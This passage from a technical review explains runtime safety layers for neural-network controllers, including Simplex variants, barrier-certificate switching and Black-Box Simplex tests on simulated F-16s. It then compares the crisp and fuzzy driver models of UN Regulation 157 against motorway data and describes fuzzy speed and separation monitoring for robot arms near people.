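Engineers usually cannot calculate R exactly, so they use a smaller region that they can prove safe, and the backup takes over more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region during operation. When a command would take the machine outside the proven region, the backup takes over, and the software then tries to prove that the backup would also have kept the machine safe starting from the state just avoided. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the region and allows the same command next time.

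In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead prepare several backup controllers and calculate beforehand where each one is safe under different conditions. The decision module combines these results for the current situation. They tested this on a physical path-following robot whose primary controller was a neural network trained by imitation. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

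### Handing control back to the network

In the original Simplex design, the primary controller stayed disabled after a switch until someone re-enabled it. Neural Simplex, the 2019 design by Phan and colleagues, returns control automatically and retrains the network in the meantime.

The rover's network gets control back once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away, which is the 41 cm needed at top speed plus the 40 cm the rover can cover in five control periods. The gap works like the hysteresis on the cart. The exact return distance does not affect safety, as long as the condition for switching to the backup is false at that distance.

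While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands. The software simulates what each command would have done and trains the network on the result, with a large penalty for commands that would have triggered a switch. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over 456 times and drove for about 71,000 time steps, each of which provided one training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the safety layer from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. The improvement was not steady, since after 20,000 updates more runs timed out than before. Training and testing also used the same obstacles, so the gain may be smaller in new surroundings.

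Phan and colleagues' other main simulated case was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. The backup controller can turn off the pump but can't remove insulin the patient has already received. The switching module therefore has to predict the effect of that insulin and switch before blood sugar is too low. They deliberately undertrained the network, and the backup stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs and none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

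### Switching just before it is too late

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching condition automatically from a barrier function h, which is positive while the backup can still keep the system safe. The decision module uses the current value of h and its rates of change to predict h one control period ahead under the proposed command. It then subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the state could leave the range for which that error bound is valid.

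For the cart that brakes at 4 m/s², h can be the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/8.

At 2 m/s, with 100 checks a second, a full-acceleration command uses up about 4 cm of this reserve in one control period, so the module switches 54 cm before the line. If the network coasts, it uses up 2 cm, and the module switches at 52 cm. If the network is already braking at full force, it uses up none of the reserve, so the module does not switch. A fixed threshold would have to be 54 cm in all three cases.

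A 2025 extension, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, covers systems whose equations engineers know only approximately, as long as they can bound the error. Its tests used neural networks that control simulated microgrids, which are small local power grids. On average, the backup took over only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, and the system stayed safe even when attackers manipulated the neural network. Switching late gives the neural network more freedom but leaves little room for errors outside the stated bound. The cart travels a few centimetres in a few control periods, which is less than the 10 cm sensor bias that made it cross the line under the crisp design.

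### Checking the plan instead of the backup

The backup can itself be hard to verify, especially if it has to coordinate many vehicles. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, replace this verification with a check during operation. Each control period has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and ends in a condition that is safe for good, such as standing still.
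3. The decision module simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another that has passed the check, so it always has a safe plan, and the proof holds even if both controllers are faulty. The proof still requires an accurate model or one with a known error bound. If the model has errors, the module has to check all the states they could lead to, which took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots.

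Sheikhi and colleagues also tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated groups of F-16s spaced evenly around a circle. The primary controller, an ordinary autopilot, flew every aircraft straight across, so they would all have met in the middle. The backup used neural networks compressed from the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of these networks had covered only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

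The check also avoided needless detours. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Adding the check reduced the minimum separation to 1,600 feet, and the aircraft flew much closer to their intended straight lines.

Simulation speed is the main practical obstacle. The software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time and chose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft one after another could predict only about seven seconds of flight for each, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without faster code or several processors, a real system would often fall back on its stored plan.

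### A blend that passes a check

With many robots, one unsafe pair forces the whole group back to the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues address this with what they call command blending, which chooses between the new command and the stored plan for each robot instead of averaging them. When the proposed plan fails, the decision module gives one robot its part of the stored plan, leaves the others with their new commands, and checks the combination. It continues robot by robot until a combination passes. In the worst case, every robot ends up on the stored plan, which is already known to be safe.

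The test used simulated robots that had to swap sides across a circle. Both controllers planned by optimisation, without neural networks. The table gives the share of robots that reached or came close to their destination, averaged over 20 simulations for each group size.

| Robots | All switch together | Switch one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

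When all the robots switched controllers together, larger groups got stuck in a loop, moving inwards under the primary controller and outwards under the backup.

The repeated check makes this blend safe, and it would also make a weighted average safe, because the proof allows any proposed command. Under the unchecked average of full acceleration and full braking, the cart reached the line at its entry speed. With a continuous check on the 1 m ramp, the averaging would continue until the cart was 71 cm from the line and had sped up to 2.38 m/s. Full braking would then stop it exactly at the line. The averaging adds no safety here, and the cart has to brake from a higher speed than it would under the plain crisp stop.

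It is hard to prove that an average is safe without such a check. Jäger and colleagues point out that the two controllers' commands can cancel each other, or hold the machine at a point where neither controller alone would have left it. The designer may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary to rule this out everywhere, which gives up some of the learned controller's performance.

### Training with the layer switched on

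A safety layer can also protect a machine while its network is learning by trial and error, but the network may come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks to find out how often this happens. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms, four kinds of safety layer and several ways of feeding the layer's interventions back into training, with ten random seeds for each combination. They tested every trained network with and without the layer.

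In the docking tasks, every layer enforced a graded speed limit that fell as the distance shrank, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Half of the layers enforced the limits by switching to a backup controller, as in Simplex, and the other half by making the smallest correction that kept the command safe.

Networks trained with minimal correction began to succeed earlier, but those trained with switching needed less data to reach high scores and did better in the end. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the backup taking over only at the last moment, which lets the network try more actions, whereas constant small corrections steer it away from the boundary and produce more repetitive data. The best results came from switching with a boundary computed in advance. Layers that found the boundary by simulating the backup during operation were less consistent.

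Some networks did come to depend on the layer. These are the docking success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a switching layer that simulated its backup. The penalty is a small amount subtracted from the reward each time the layer intervenes.

| Task and training | Tested with layer | Tested without layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
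| 3D, penalty | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the same setups succeeded every time, with or without the layer. Whether a network became dependent also varied with the random seed, so one successful training run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. When violations during training are harmless, as in a simulator, the most reliable choice was to train without the layer and penalise the violations themselves.

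Recording the layer's corrected command as if the network had chosen it worked badly, because the network was then not trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. In the 2D task with PPO and a switching layer whose boundary was fixed in advance, networks trained this way never docked, with or without the layer. Phan and colleagues had found the same problem with a pendulum in 2019. Their networks trained on the backup's substitute commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, while those penalised for their own unsafe commands did so in none.

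*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a larger benefit from the layer. Learned controllers kept a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor much less steady without it, but the experiment also removed the penalty, so it does not show which of the two helped.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues, including Lui Sha, make the newest case for averaging in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). They argue that the network learns little from a hard switch, because once the backup takes over, the network's proposals no longer affect what happens. Their system, AutoSafe, blends the learned command with a safe one, whose weight λ rises with risk. The training signal passes through the average, and the network's random exploration shrinks as risk grows. In simulated tasks, AutoSafe was as safe as standard safety filters and performed at least as well as other safe-learning methods.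 The researchers also trained it on a physical cart-pole.

The system chooses the smallest λ that keeps the probability of an unsafe command below a set tolerance. Suppose the network's commands leave a safety margin of 10 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the safe command leaves 50 cm. If the margins follow a bell curve, a tolerance of 1% gives λ = 0.21. The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two commands, which is only approximately true. The tolerance applies to each command separately, so a machine that issued 100 commands a second and stayed at the 1% limit would break the safety condition about once a second. AutoSafe therefore allows hard triggers, which check the individual command and can override the average.

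## Crisp and fuzzy driver models in the UN rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, contains a crisp driver model and a fuzzy one. Engineers simulate both as benchmarks to decide which crashes an automated car should have been able to prevent. Neither is a safety layer, and no car has to carry either. Comparing them is still a useful test of graded braking, because both models react to the same traffic only by braking, the crisp one all-or-nothing and the fuzzy one by degrees. Researchers have also tested both against recordings of human drivers.

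The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads without pedestrians or cyclists while a driver stays ready to take over. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

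*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits an active system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Annex 3 gives guidance on what "preventable" means in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers simulate a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, it counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it.

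An error in the benchmark therefore changes what the rule requires. If the simulated driver brakes too late, the rule allows crashes that a careful person would have avoided, and if it brakes too early, the rule sets a standard that careful people could not meet.

### The crisp model

The regulation calls the crisp model "performance model 1". In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without causing any reaction.
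2. Once the other car leaves this zone, the simulated driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes can come on.
4. The simulated driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is less than 2 seconds. Braking then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

The two delays are the same however fast the other car moves sideways. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, it has moved about 1.5 m from the centre of its lane when the brakes come on, and at 1.8 m/s it has moved 2.4 m. In the cut-in examples that accompany the regulation, only 1.6 m separates the sides of the two cars at the start, so a car that moves over quickly is in the way before braking begins.

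### The fuzzy model

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the fuzzy model, "performance model 2" in the regulation. They described and tested it in Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. It first checks whether the other car is likely to end up in front of the automated car at all. The check finds a risk only if the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the automated car, and if

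sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time the other car needs to move across. The right side is the time the automated car needs to pass it completely, plus a small margin. If the automated car would finish passing first, the model does not brake.

If the check finds a risk, the model calculates two fuzzy metrics from the gap ahead. Each is a membership function that is 0 beyond a "safe" distance, 1 below an "unsafe" distance, and linear in between.

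The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) allows for the possibility that the other car will suddenly brake at 7 m/s². With u for the speed of the automated car and w for the speed of the other car, in metres per second, its two distances are

d_safe = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7).

In both formulas, the first term is the distance covered during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The second is the automated car's braking distance, at a comfortable 4 m/s² for the safe distance and at a maximum of 6 m/s² for the unsafe one. Both formulas then subtract the other car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward while it brakes. The 2 m is the gap that should remain when both cars have stopped. The model subtracts another 2 m from the measured gap before comparing it with these distances.

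The Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS) assumes that the other car keeps its speed, so only the closing speed c = u − w matters. If the automated car is holding a steady speed, the distances are

d_safe = 0.75c + c²/(2 × 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75c + c²/(2 × 6).

If the automated car is already braking, the full formula takes this into account, up to 4 m/s², and both distances shrink.

The two metrics determine how hard the simulated driver brakes:

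- If CFS is 0, the braking is 4 × PFS, in m/s².
- If CFS is above 0, the braking is 4 + 2 × CFS.

Braking starts after the reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in the crisp model. The model is close to a Takagi-Sugeno controller, so it can reach its full braking of 6 m/s², unlike the Mamdani brake on the cart.

### A cut-in at 30 against 20 m/s

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car doing 20 m/s starts to move into its lane. For these speeds, the PFS distances are 108.4 m and 68.9 m. With the extra 2 m, PFS rises from 0 at a gap of 110.4 m to 1 at 70.9 m. At a gap of 90 m it is

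(110.4 − 90) / (110.4 − 70.9) = 0.52,

so the model brakes at 4 × 0.52 ≈ 2.1 m/s².

The closing speed is 10 m/s, so CFS rises from 0 at a gap of 20 m to 1 at 15.8 m. At 18 m it is 0.48, and the fuzzy model brakes at 4 + 2 × 0.48 ≈ 5 m/s². The crisp model does nothing until the time to collision drops below 2 seconds, which happens when the gap falls below 20 m.

Mattas and colleagues also compared the two models with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye that can be placed on top of any driving software. RSS is crisp, but like PFS it allows for the car ahead braking hard. It also assumes that the automated car might accelerate during its reaction time. With the values that Mattas and colleagues chose, its minimum safe distance in this example is

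22.5 + 0.8 + 32.25²/(2 × 6) − 20²/(2 × 6) = 76.7 m.

RSS requires no reaction above this distance. Below it, if the sideways distance is also too short, RSS requires braking of at least 6 m/s². The table shows the braking (in m/s²) that each model requires if both cars are still at their original speeds and the reaction times have passed.

| Gap | Crisp driver model | RSS | Fuzzy driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
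| 120 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 m | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 75 m | 0 | at least 6 | 3.6 |
| 50 m | 0 | at least 6 | 4.0 |
| 18 m | 7.6 | at least 6 | 5.0 |
| 15 m | 7.6 | at least 6 | 6.0 |

If the other car holds its speed, the crisp model brakes in time. It starts braking when the gap is 20 m and matches the other car's speed with about 10 m left. The early braking of the fuzzy model and RSS matters if the other car brakes too. If the other car brakes to a standstill at 7 m/s² when the gap is 50 m, the automated car has 79 m to stop, which is the gap plus the other car's braking distance of 29 m. With the delays and braking of the crisp model, it needs 103 m to stop from 30 m/s, so it crashes.

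The crisp model's 2-second threshold is also too short at high closing speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while the threshold distance grows only in proportion to it. Above a closing speed of about 26 m/s (93 km/h), a driver who waits until the time to collision is 2 seconds cannot avoid the crash by braking at 7.6 m/s².

### Ordinary traffic on German motorways

Mattas and colleagues tested the models for two kinds of error on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded at six places on motorways near Cologne.

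To find crashes that a benchmark wrongly excuses, they used the 99 most severe cut-ins. The human drivers had avoided a crash in every one, so a good benchmark should too. To find needless braking, they took 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes and counted how often each model braked. They also included a fourth model, a simple formula from the main text of the original regulation. It requires a car to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than 0.35 seconds plus the closing speed divided by 12.

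| Model | Crashes in 99 severe cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the original regulation | 14 | 0 |
| Crisp driver model | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy driver model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cases where the formula or the crisp model crashed, the human drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had seen the cut-in coming and slowed down early. The fuzzy model avoided the same crashes without braking harder than 4 m/s².

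The drawback was that the fuzzy model braked needlessly in 6.5% of the pairs, twenty times as often as RSS. But it braked much more gently. RSS can only brake hard or not at all, whereas the fuzzy model's mix of light and heavy braking was similar to that of the human drivers, and it braked hard even less often than they did. The human drivers slowed down at least once in 78% of the pairs, though often for reasons unrelated to the neighbouring vehicle.

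Mattas and colleagues tested a more cautious version of the fuzzy model than the one in the regulation. They set comfortable braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², which lengthens the safe distance. In the example above, their version would start braking at a gap of 148 m instead of 110 m. The regulation's version would therefore probably brake less often when it doesn't need to, but it also has less room to avoid a crash.

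The test has two other weaknesses. The highD recordings contain no crashes, and Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that studying such rare events would require a far larger collection. They were also testing a model they had developed and wanted in the regulation.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) independently tested the driver models on more dangerous situations. They used recordings from SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 volunteers in the United States drove cars fitted with cameras and a front radar. They selected 38 cut-ins in which the driver had to brake suddenly to avoid a crash.

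They reconstructed the movements of both cars from the video. They then removed the human driver's reaction, so that the car continued at a constant speed, and let each model control the braking. The other car always repeated its original movements. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The other 14 therefore show when a model would have braked but not whether it can prevent a crash.

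| Result in 38 near-crashes | Crisp driver model | Fuzzy driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The crisp model braked in 34 events, a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human driver. In all three of its crashes, the other car moved over quickly, which is when the model's fixed delays do the most harm. None of the four events in which it did not brake ended in a crash. In three of them, the time to collision was still above 2 seconds when the delays had passed, and then increased because the other car sped up.

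Across all 38 events, the fuzzy model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans. In five events it was more than 2 seconds early, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the crisp model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy one may be too careful.

The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on timing. Only three events separate the two models, and if the models were equally good at avoiding crashes, all three would favour the same model one time in four by chance. The human drivers have a perfect record because only near-crashes were selected, and in a near-crash the driver has by definition avoided a collision. The test could therefore show a model doing worse than these drivers at avoiding crashes, but not better.

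The selection of drivers also affects the timing. The sample left out drivers who were distracted or who steered out of the way, and two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues expect younger drivers to notice hazards more slowly, but leaving out distracted drivers means the sample notices them sooner.

A driver model that brakes too early can set an unfair benchmark. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane, as cars often do, and cuts in a second or two later. The fuzzy model brakes at the first drift, so it is already slower when the car cuts in, and it avoids a crash. A careful person would have ignored the drift and might have crashed. Under the regulation, the crash would then count as preventable, and the automated car would be expected to avoid it.

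### How much of the difference comes from grading

The fuzzy model did better on safety and worse on needless interventions, but graded braking may not be the only reason, because the crisp and fuzzy models differ in much more than grading. The fuzzy model predicts where the other car is heading, allows for that car braking hard, and has no separate perception time. The crisp model brakes harder once it starts.

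A very sudden cut-in shows how much these other differences matter. Suppose both models detect the other car at the same moment and it then holds 20 m/s. The crisp model closes 11.5 m during its 1.15 seconds of perception and delay and another 9.5 m while braking, so it needs a gap of 21 m to avoid a crash. The fuzzy model closes 7.5 m during its 0.75 seconds and about 10.6 m while braking, so it needs about 18 m. The perception time adds 4 m to the gap the crisp model needs, and its stronger braking reduces that gap by a little over 1 m. Grading makes no difference here because at such a short gap the fuzzy model calls for full braking almost immediately.

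RSS is a fairer comparison because it also reacts to what the other car might do, as the fuzzy model does, but with a crisp threshold. In the highD test, RSS avoided all 99 crashes too. Anticipation therefore prevented the crashes, and a crisp rule can anticipate as well as a fuzzy one. The fuzzy model's graded response made the braking gentler and more frequent.

In simulated cut-ins at larger distances, RSS avoided some crashes that the fuzzy model did not, because it braked at full force from the start while the fuzzy model was still braking gently. RSS did worse when the other car was close, much slower and changing lanes gradually. The automated car could have driven past, but RSS made it brake, and the two collided. The fuzzy model avoided these collisions because its sideways check showed that the automated car would be past in time. This check is an ordinary inequality with a crisp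 threshold, so the advantage did not come from grading here either.

The models perform about equally well when they cannot anticipate the hazard, such as when the car ahead swerves out and reveals a stationary obstacle. In simulations of this scenario at up to 130 km/h, Mattas and colleagues found that all three driver models failed in a few cases, and that the outcome depended on reaction time and maximum braking.

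Their simulations of a car ahead braking suddenly show little about the effect of grading, because the two models started at different distances from that car. The crisp model followed 2 seconds behind, or 60 m at 30 m/s. The fuzzy model started at the distance where PFS is 0, which was 112 m at that speed. Neither model crashed, but the fuzzy model had almost twice the room, much as the graded ramp did in the first comparison on the cart.

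Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a learned driving system in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a simulated car to provoke crashes with the system, then used the benchmarks to judge whether the system could have avoided them. In simulated city traffic, the fuzzy model classed 88.7% of the crashes as preventable, the crisp driver model 79.7% and RSS 97.1%. The strictest and the most lenient benchmark were thus both crisp. The fuzzy model's figure may be somewhat high, because Xiao and colleagues designed the provoking car to cause crashes that this model would have avoided. On roundabouts, the figure fell to 57.5%, because the model's driver can only brake and so has fewer ways to avoid a car coming from the side.

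### Crisp edges inside the fuzzy model

The fuzzy model also has hard thresholds, and one of them probably explains much of the needless braking. The sideways check tests whether the other car would move across before the automated car has passed it. If the two cars are travelling at nearly the same speed, passing takes a very long time, so even a tiny drift is enough to trigger the check.

Suppose the automated car is doing 30 m/s and a car 40 m ahead in the next lane is doing 29 m/s. Each car is 5 m long, and the sideways gap between them is 1.6 m. Passing would take 50 seconds. If the other car drifts towards the automated car at 3 cm per second, it would take 53 seconds to close the sideways gap, which is longer than the pass, so the model does nothing. At 4 cm per second it would take 40 seconds, so the check finds a risk. PFS is already 0.99 at this distance, so the model brakes at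 3.9 m/s², almost its full comfortable braking.

A difference of one centimetre per second in the drift thus changes the braking from zero to 3.9 m/s². The braking stops as soon as the other car drifts back, but it is far less gradual than the word "fuzzy" suggests. The cars are also in no immediate danger, since at a closing speed of 1 m/s they would take 40 seconds to touch even if they were in the same lane. Olleja and colleagues identify the model's main flaw as predicting that the paths will cross while ignoring how urgent the situation is. They suggest adding the time until the other car enters the lane.

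Mattas and colleagues observed that a small change in speed could turn a crash into a situation that needed no braking. They added the 0.1-second margin, the same remedy used for a hard interlock, to reduce the effect of sensor errors.

The model's braking can also jump where it switches from PFS to CFS, because the rule that chooses between them is crisp even though each membership function is continuous. In the cut-in at 30 against 20 m/s, the change is smooth, because PFS has reached 1 and the braking has reached 4 m/s² long before CFS rises above 0. With a stationary car ahead, the two metrics start to rise above 0 at almost the same distance. At 30 m/s, PFS gives braking of only 0.4 m/s² when the gap is just over 135 m. Just under 135 m, CFS is above 0 and the braking jumps to 4 m/s². The limit on how quickly braking builds up spreads this jump over about 0.3 seconds, but a difference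 of a few centimetres still changes the braking tenfold.

CFS can itself become a step function. If the automated car is already braking hard enough to match the other car's speed within the reaction time, the safe and unsafe distances are equal, and CFS jumps from 0 to 1.

### The price of braking early

Some early braking would remain even without the sharp edges. In the cut-in example, the fuzzy model starts to slow down at 110 m and RSS at 77 m. A driver who brakes gently has to begin sooner, like the cart on its ramp. In most cases the other car stays in its lane or keeps its speed, so the gentle braking was unnecessary.

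In a benchmark, this does not affect passengers, because only the simulated driver brakes. The regulation requires a real car to avoid the crashes that the model avoids, but not to brake when the model does. A car that reacts faster or can steer around the obstacle may brake later and still meet the standard.

In a safety layer, the same rule would slow a real car. Mattas and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, since mild braking disturbs traffic less than the rare but violent braking of RSS. Olleja and colleagues are more critical, warning that a car that brakes whenever the fuzzy model does could annoy its passengers and endanger the traffic behind it, because other drivers would not expect it to slow down. The highD test cannot settle this because the surrounding vehicles were recorded and could not react to the braking.

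Early intervention would have been a nuisance to F-16 pilots, but gentle early braking is more acceptable on a motorway because drivers routinely do it. The sideways check would still have to be much less sensitive than it is in the regulation's model.

### Track tests and later amendments

The fuzzy metrics have also been useful outside simulation, mainly for judging how dangerous a situation is. *Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metrics for real-time assessment of rear-end collision risk* (2020) evaluates PFS and CFS with experiments at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, in which cars with automatic emergency brakes drove towards a stationary target. CFS predicted which cars would hit the target better than time to collision did. Its value when a car began to brake was also related to the speed at which the car later hit the target, so a degree between 0 and 1 gave information about severity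 that a yes-or-no result would have lost.

Mattas and colleagues proposed using these degrees to sort test scenarios by difficulty. A cut-in that the fuzzy model can handle is difficult if CFS exceeds 0.9 at any point, easy if CFS never exceeds 0.9 and PFS stays below 0.85, and of medium difficulty otherwise. An authority could then check that a manufacturer's tests include enough difficult cases.

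Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) tried this on a test track, with another vehicle changing lanes in front of an automated one. They report that such tests are feasible and that the model sorts preventable cut-ins effectively by difficulty. The results support using the model to choose tests, but the researchers did not examine whether graded braking prevents more crashes than crisp braking. Several of them had helped to develop the model.

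Both driver models in the regulation can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) extended one of them to change lanes as well. The extended model avoids more crashes and so sets a higher standard, especially when one car is much faster than the other, because steering around an obstacle then often takes less room than stopping behind it. Adding lane changes could affect which crashes count as preventable more than the choice between crisp and fuzzy braking does.

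The regulation is still changing. The UN working party responsible for automated vehicles sent a further supplement to a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British proposal of 18 May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would remove a leftover reference to the old 60 km/h limit and require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority. The summary lists no changes to the driver models in Annex 3.

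## Fuzzy speed control for a robot arm working near people

Industrial robot arms traditionally work behind fences. An arm that shares its space with people needs a safety layer instead. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, describes two main kinds. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough from people that it can stop before touching anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure.

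Since 2019, a group of Italian researchers has used fuzzy rules for speed and separation monitoring. Their rules slow a real machine, unlike the driver models in the motorway regulation. The rules adjust by degrees both the arm's speed outside its stop line and the position of the stop line itself, and these two adjustments have very different effects on safety.

### The protective separation distance

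The stop line lies at the protective separation distance, the least distance between person and robot that still lets the robot stop before contact. Its usual symbol is S, which from here on means this distance and not the safe set. Campomaggiore, Costanzo and colleagues (2019), in *A Fuzzy Inference Approach to Control Robot Speed in Human-robot Shared Workspaces*, give the specification's formula as

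S = v_H(T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R + B + C + Z_S + Z_R.

Here v_H is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_R is the robot's speed towards the person. T_R is the robot's reaction time, and T_S is the time it then takes to stop. The example uses the constants from the experiment, with assumed speeds of 1.6 m/s for the person and 0.25 m/s for the robot.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
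| v_H(T_R + T_S) | the person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.08) = 0.288 m |
| v_R T_R | the robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 m |
| B | the robot's movement while braking | 0.001 m |
| C | how far a body part can reach in before the sensors register it | 0.200 m |
| Z_S | error in the measured position of the person | 0.107 m |
| Z_R | error in the position of the robot | 0.001 m |
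| S | total | 0.62 m |

Nearly half of this distance comes from the person's movement. Halving the robot's speed would reduce S by only about a centimetre, unless it also shortened the stopping time. A designer who wants a much smaller S therefore has to assume less about how the person will move.

In the specification's longer version of the formula, the person's contribution is the integral of v_H from now until the robot has stopped. It therefore depends on the person's speed over the next 0.18 seconds, which no sensor can measure in advance, so a guarantee needs an upper limit on that speed. ISO 13855, an older standard for fixed machines, uses 2.0 m/s, or 1.6 m/s if the person is more than half a metre away. Campomaggiore notes in a master's thesis on the same project that these values do not cover running, jumping or falling.

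### A warning zone and a stop zone

A common crisp design sets two fixed zones around the robot. The robot drops to a preset lower speed when someone enters the outer warning zone and stops when someone enters the inner one, as Lettera, Costa and Callegari (2025) describe in *A Hybrid Architecture for Safe Human–Robot Industrial Tasks*.

The inner zone has to be large enough for a person walking straight at the robot. If its edge is at 0.62 m, the arm stops every time it passes someone working at a bench half a metre from its path. It also stops for a person who is already walking away. Fuzzy rules are meant to avoid such stops.

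### Three rules and a speed factor

Campomaggiore and colleagues calculate v_H and v_R as absolute values, so a person walking away at 1.6 m/s lengthens S as much as one walking towards the robot. To correct this, they multiply the terms for movement by a factor α between 0 and 1:

S = α[v_H(T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R] + B + C + Z_S + Z_R.

A Mamdani fuzzy controller calculates α from two inputs. One is the rate at which the distance between person and robot changes. The other is the dot product of their velocities, which is positive if they move in roughly the same direction and negative if they move in roughly opposite directions. There are three rules:

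- If the distance is shrinking, α is high.
- If the distance is growing and they move in opposite directions, α is small.
- If the distance is growing and they move in the same direction, α is medium.

The dot product alone would not be enough, because it is negative both when two parties walk towards each other and when they walk apart.

The layer then compares the measured distance d with S and calculates a speed factor k. When d is below S, k is 0 and the robot stops. When d is beyond a larger distance νS, where the designer chooses ν, k is 1 and the robot runs at full speed. Between these distances, k follows a smooth curve.

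The robot applies k by playing back its programmed path more slowly. In each control step, the path's clock advances by k times the normal amount, so at k = 0.5 the arm makes the same movements at half speed. The arm never leaves its path, which matters in a cell crowded with equipment.

The table compares this with fixed zones, using ν = 2, the curve k = 3x² − 2x³ with x = (d − S)/(νS − S), and a half-speed warning zone that starts at 1.24 m. For the person who is leaving, α is 0.2, which reduces S to 0.37 m.

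| Distance | Fixed zones | Fuzzy, person approaching | Fuzzy, person leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.00 m | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| 0.70 m | 50% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.50 m | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.35 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

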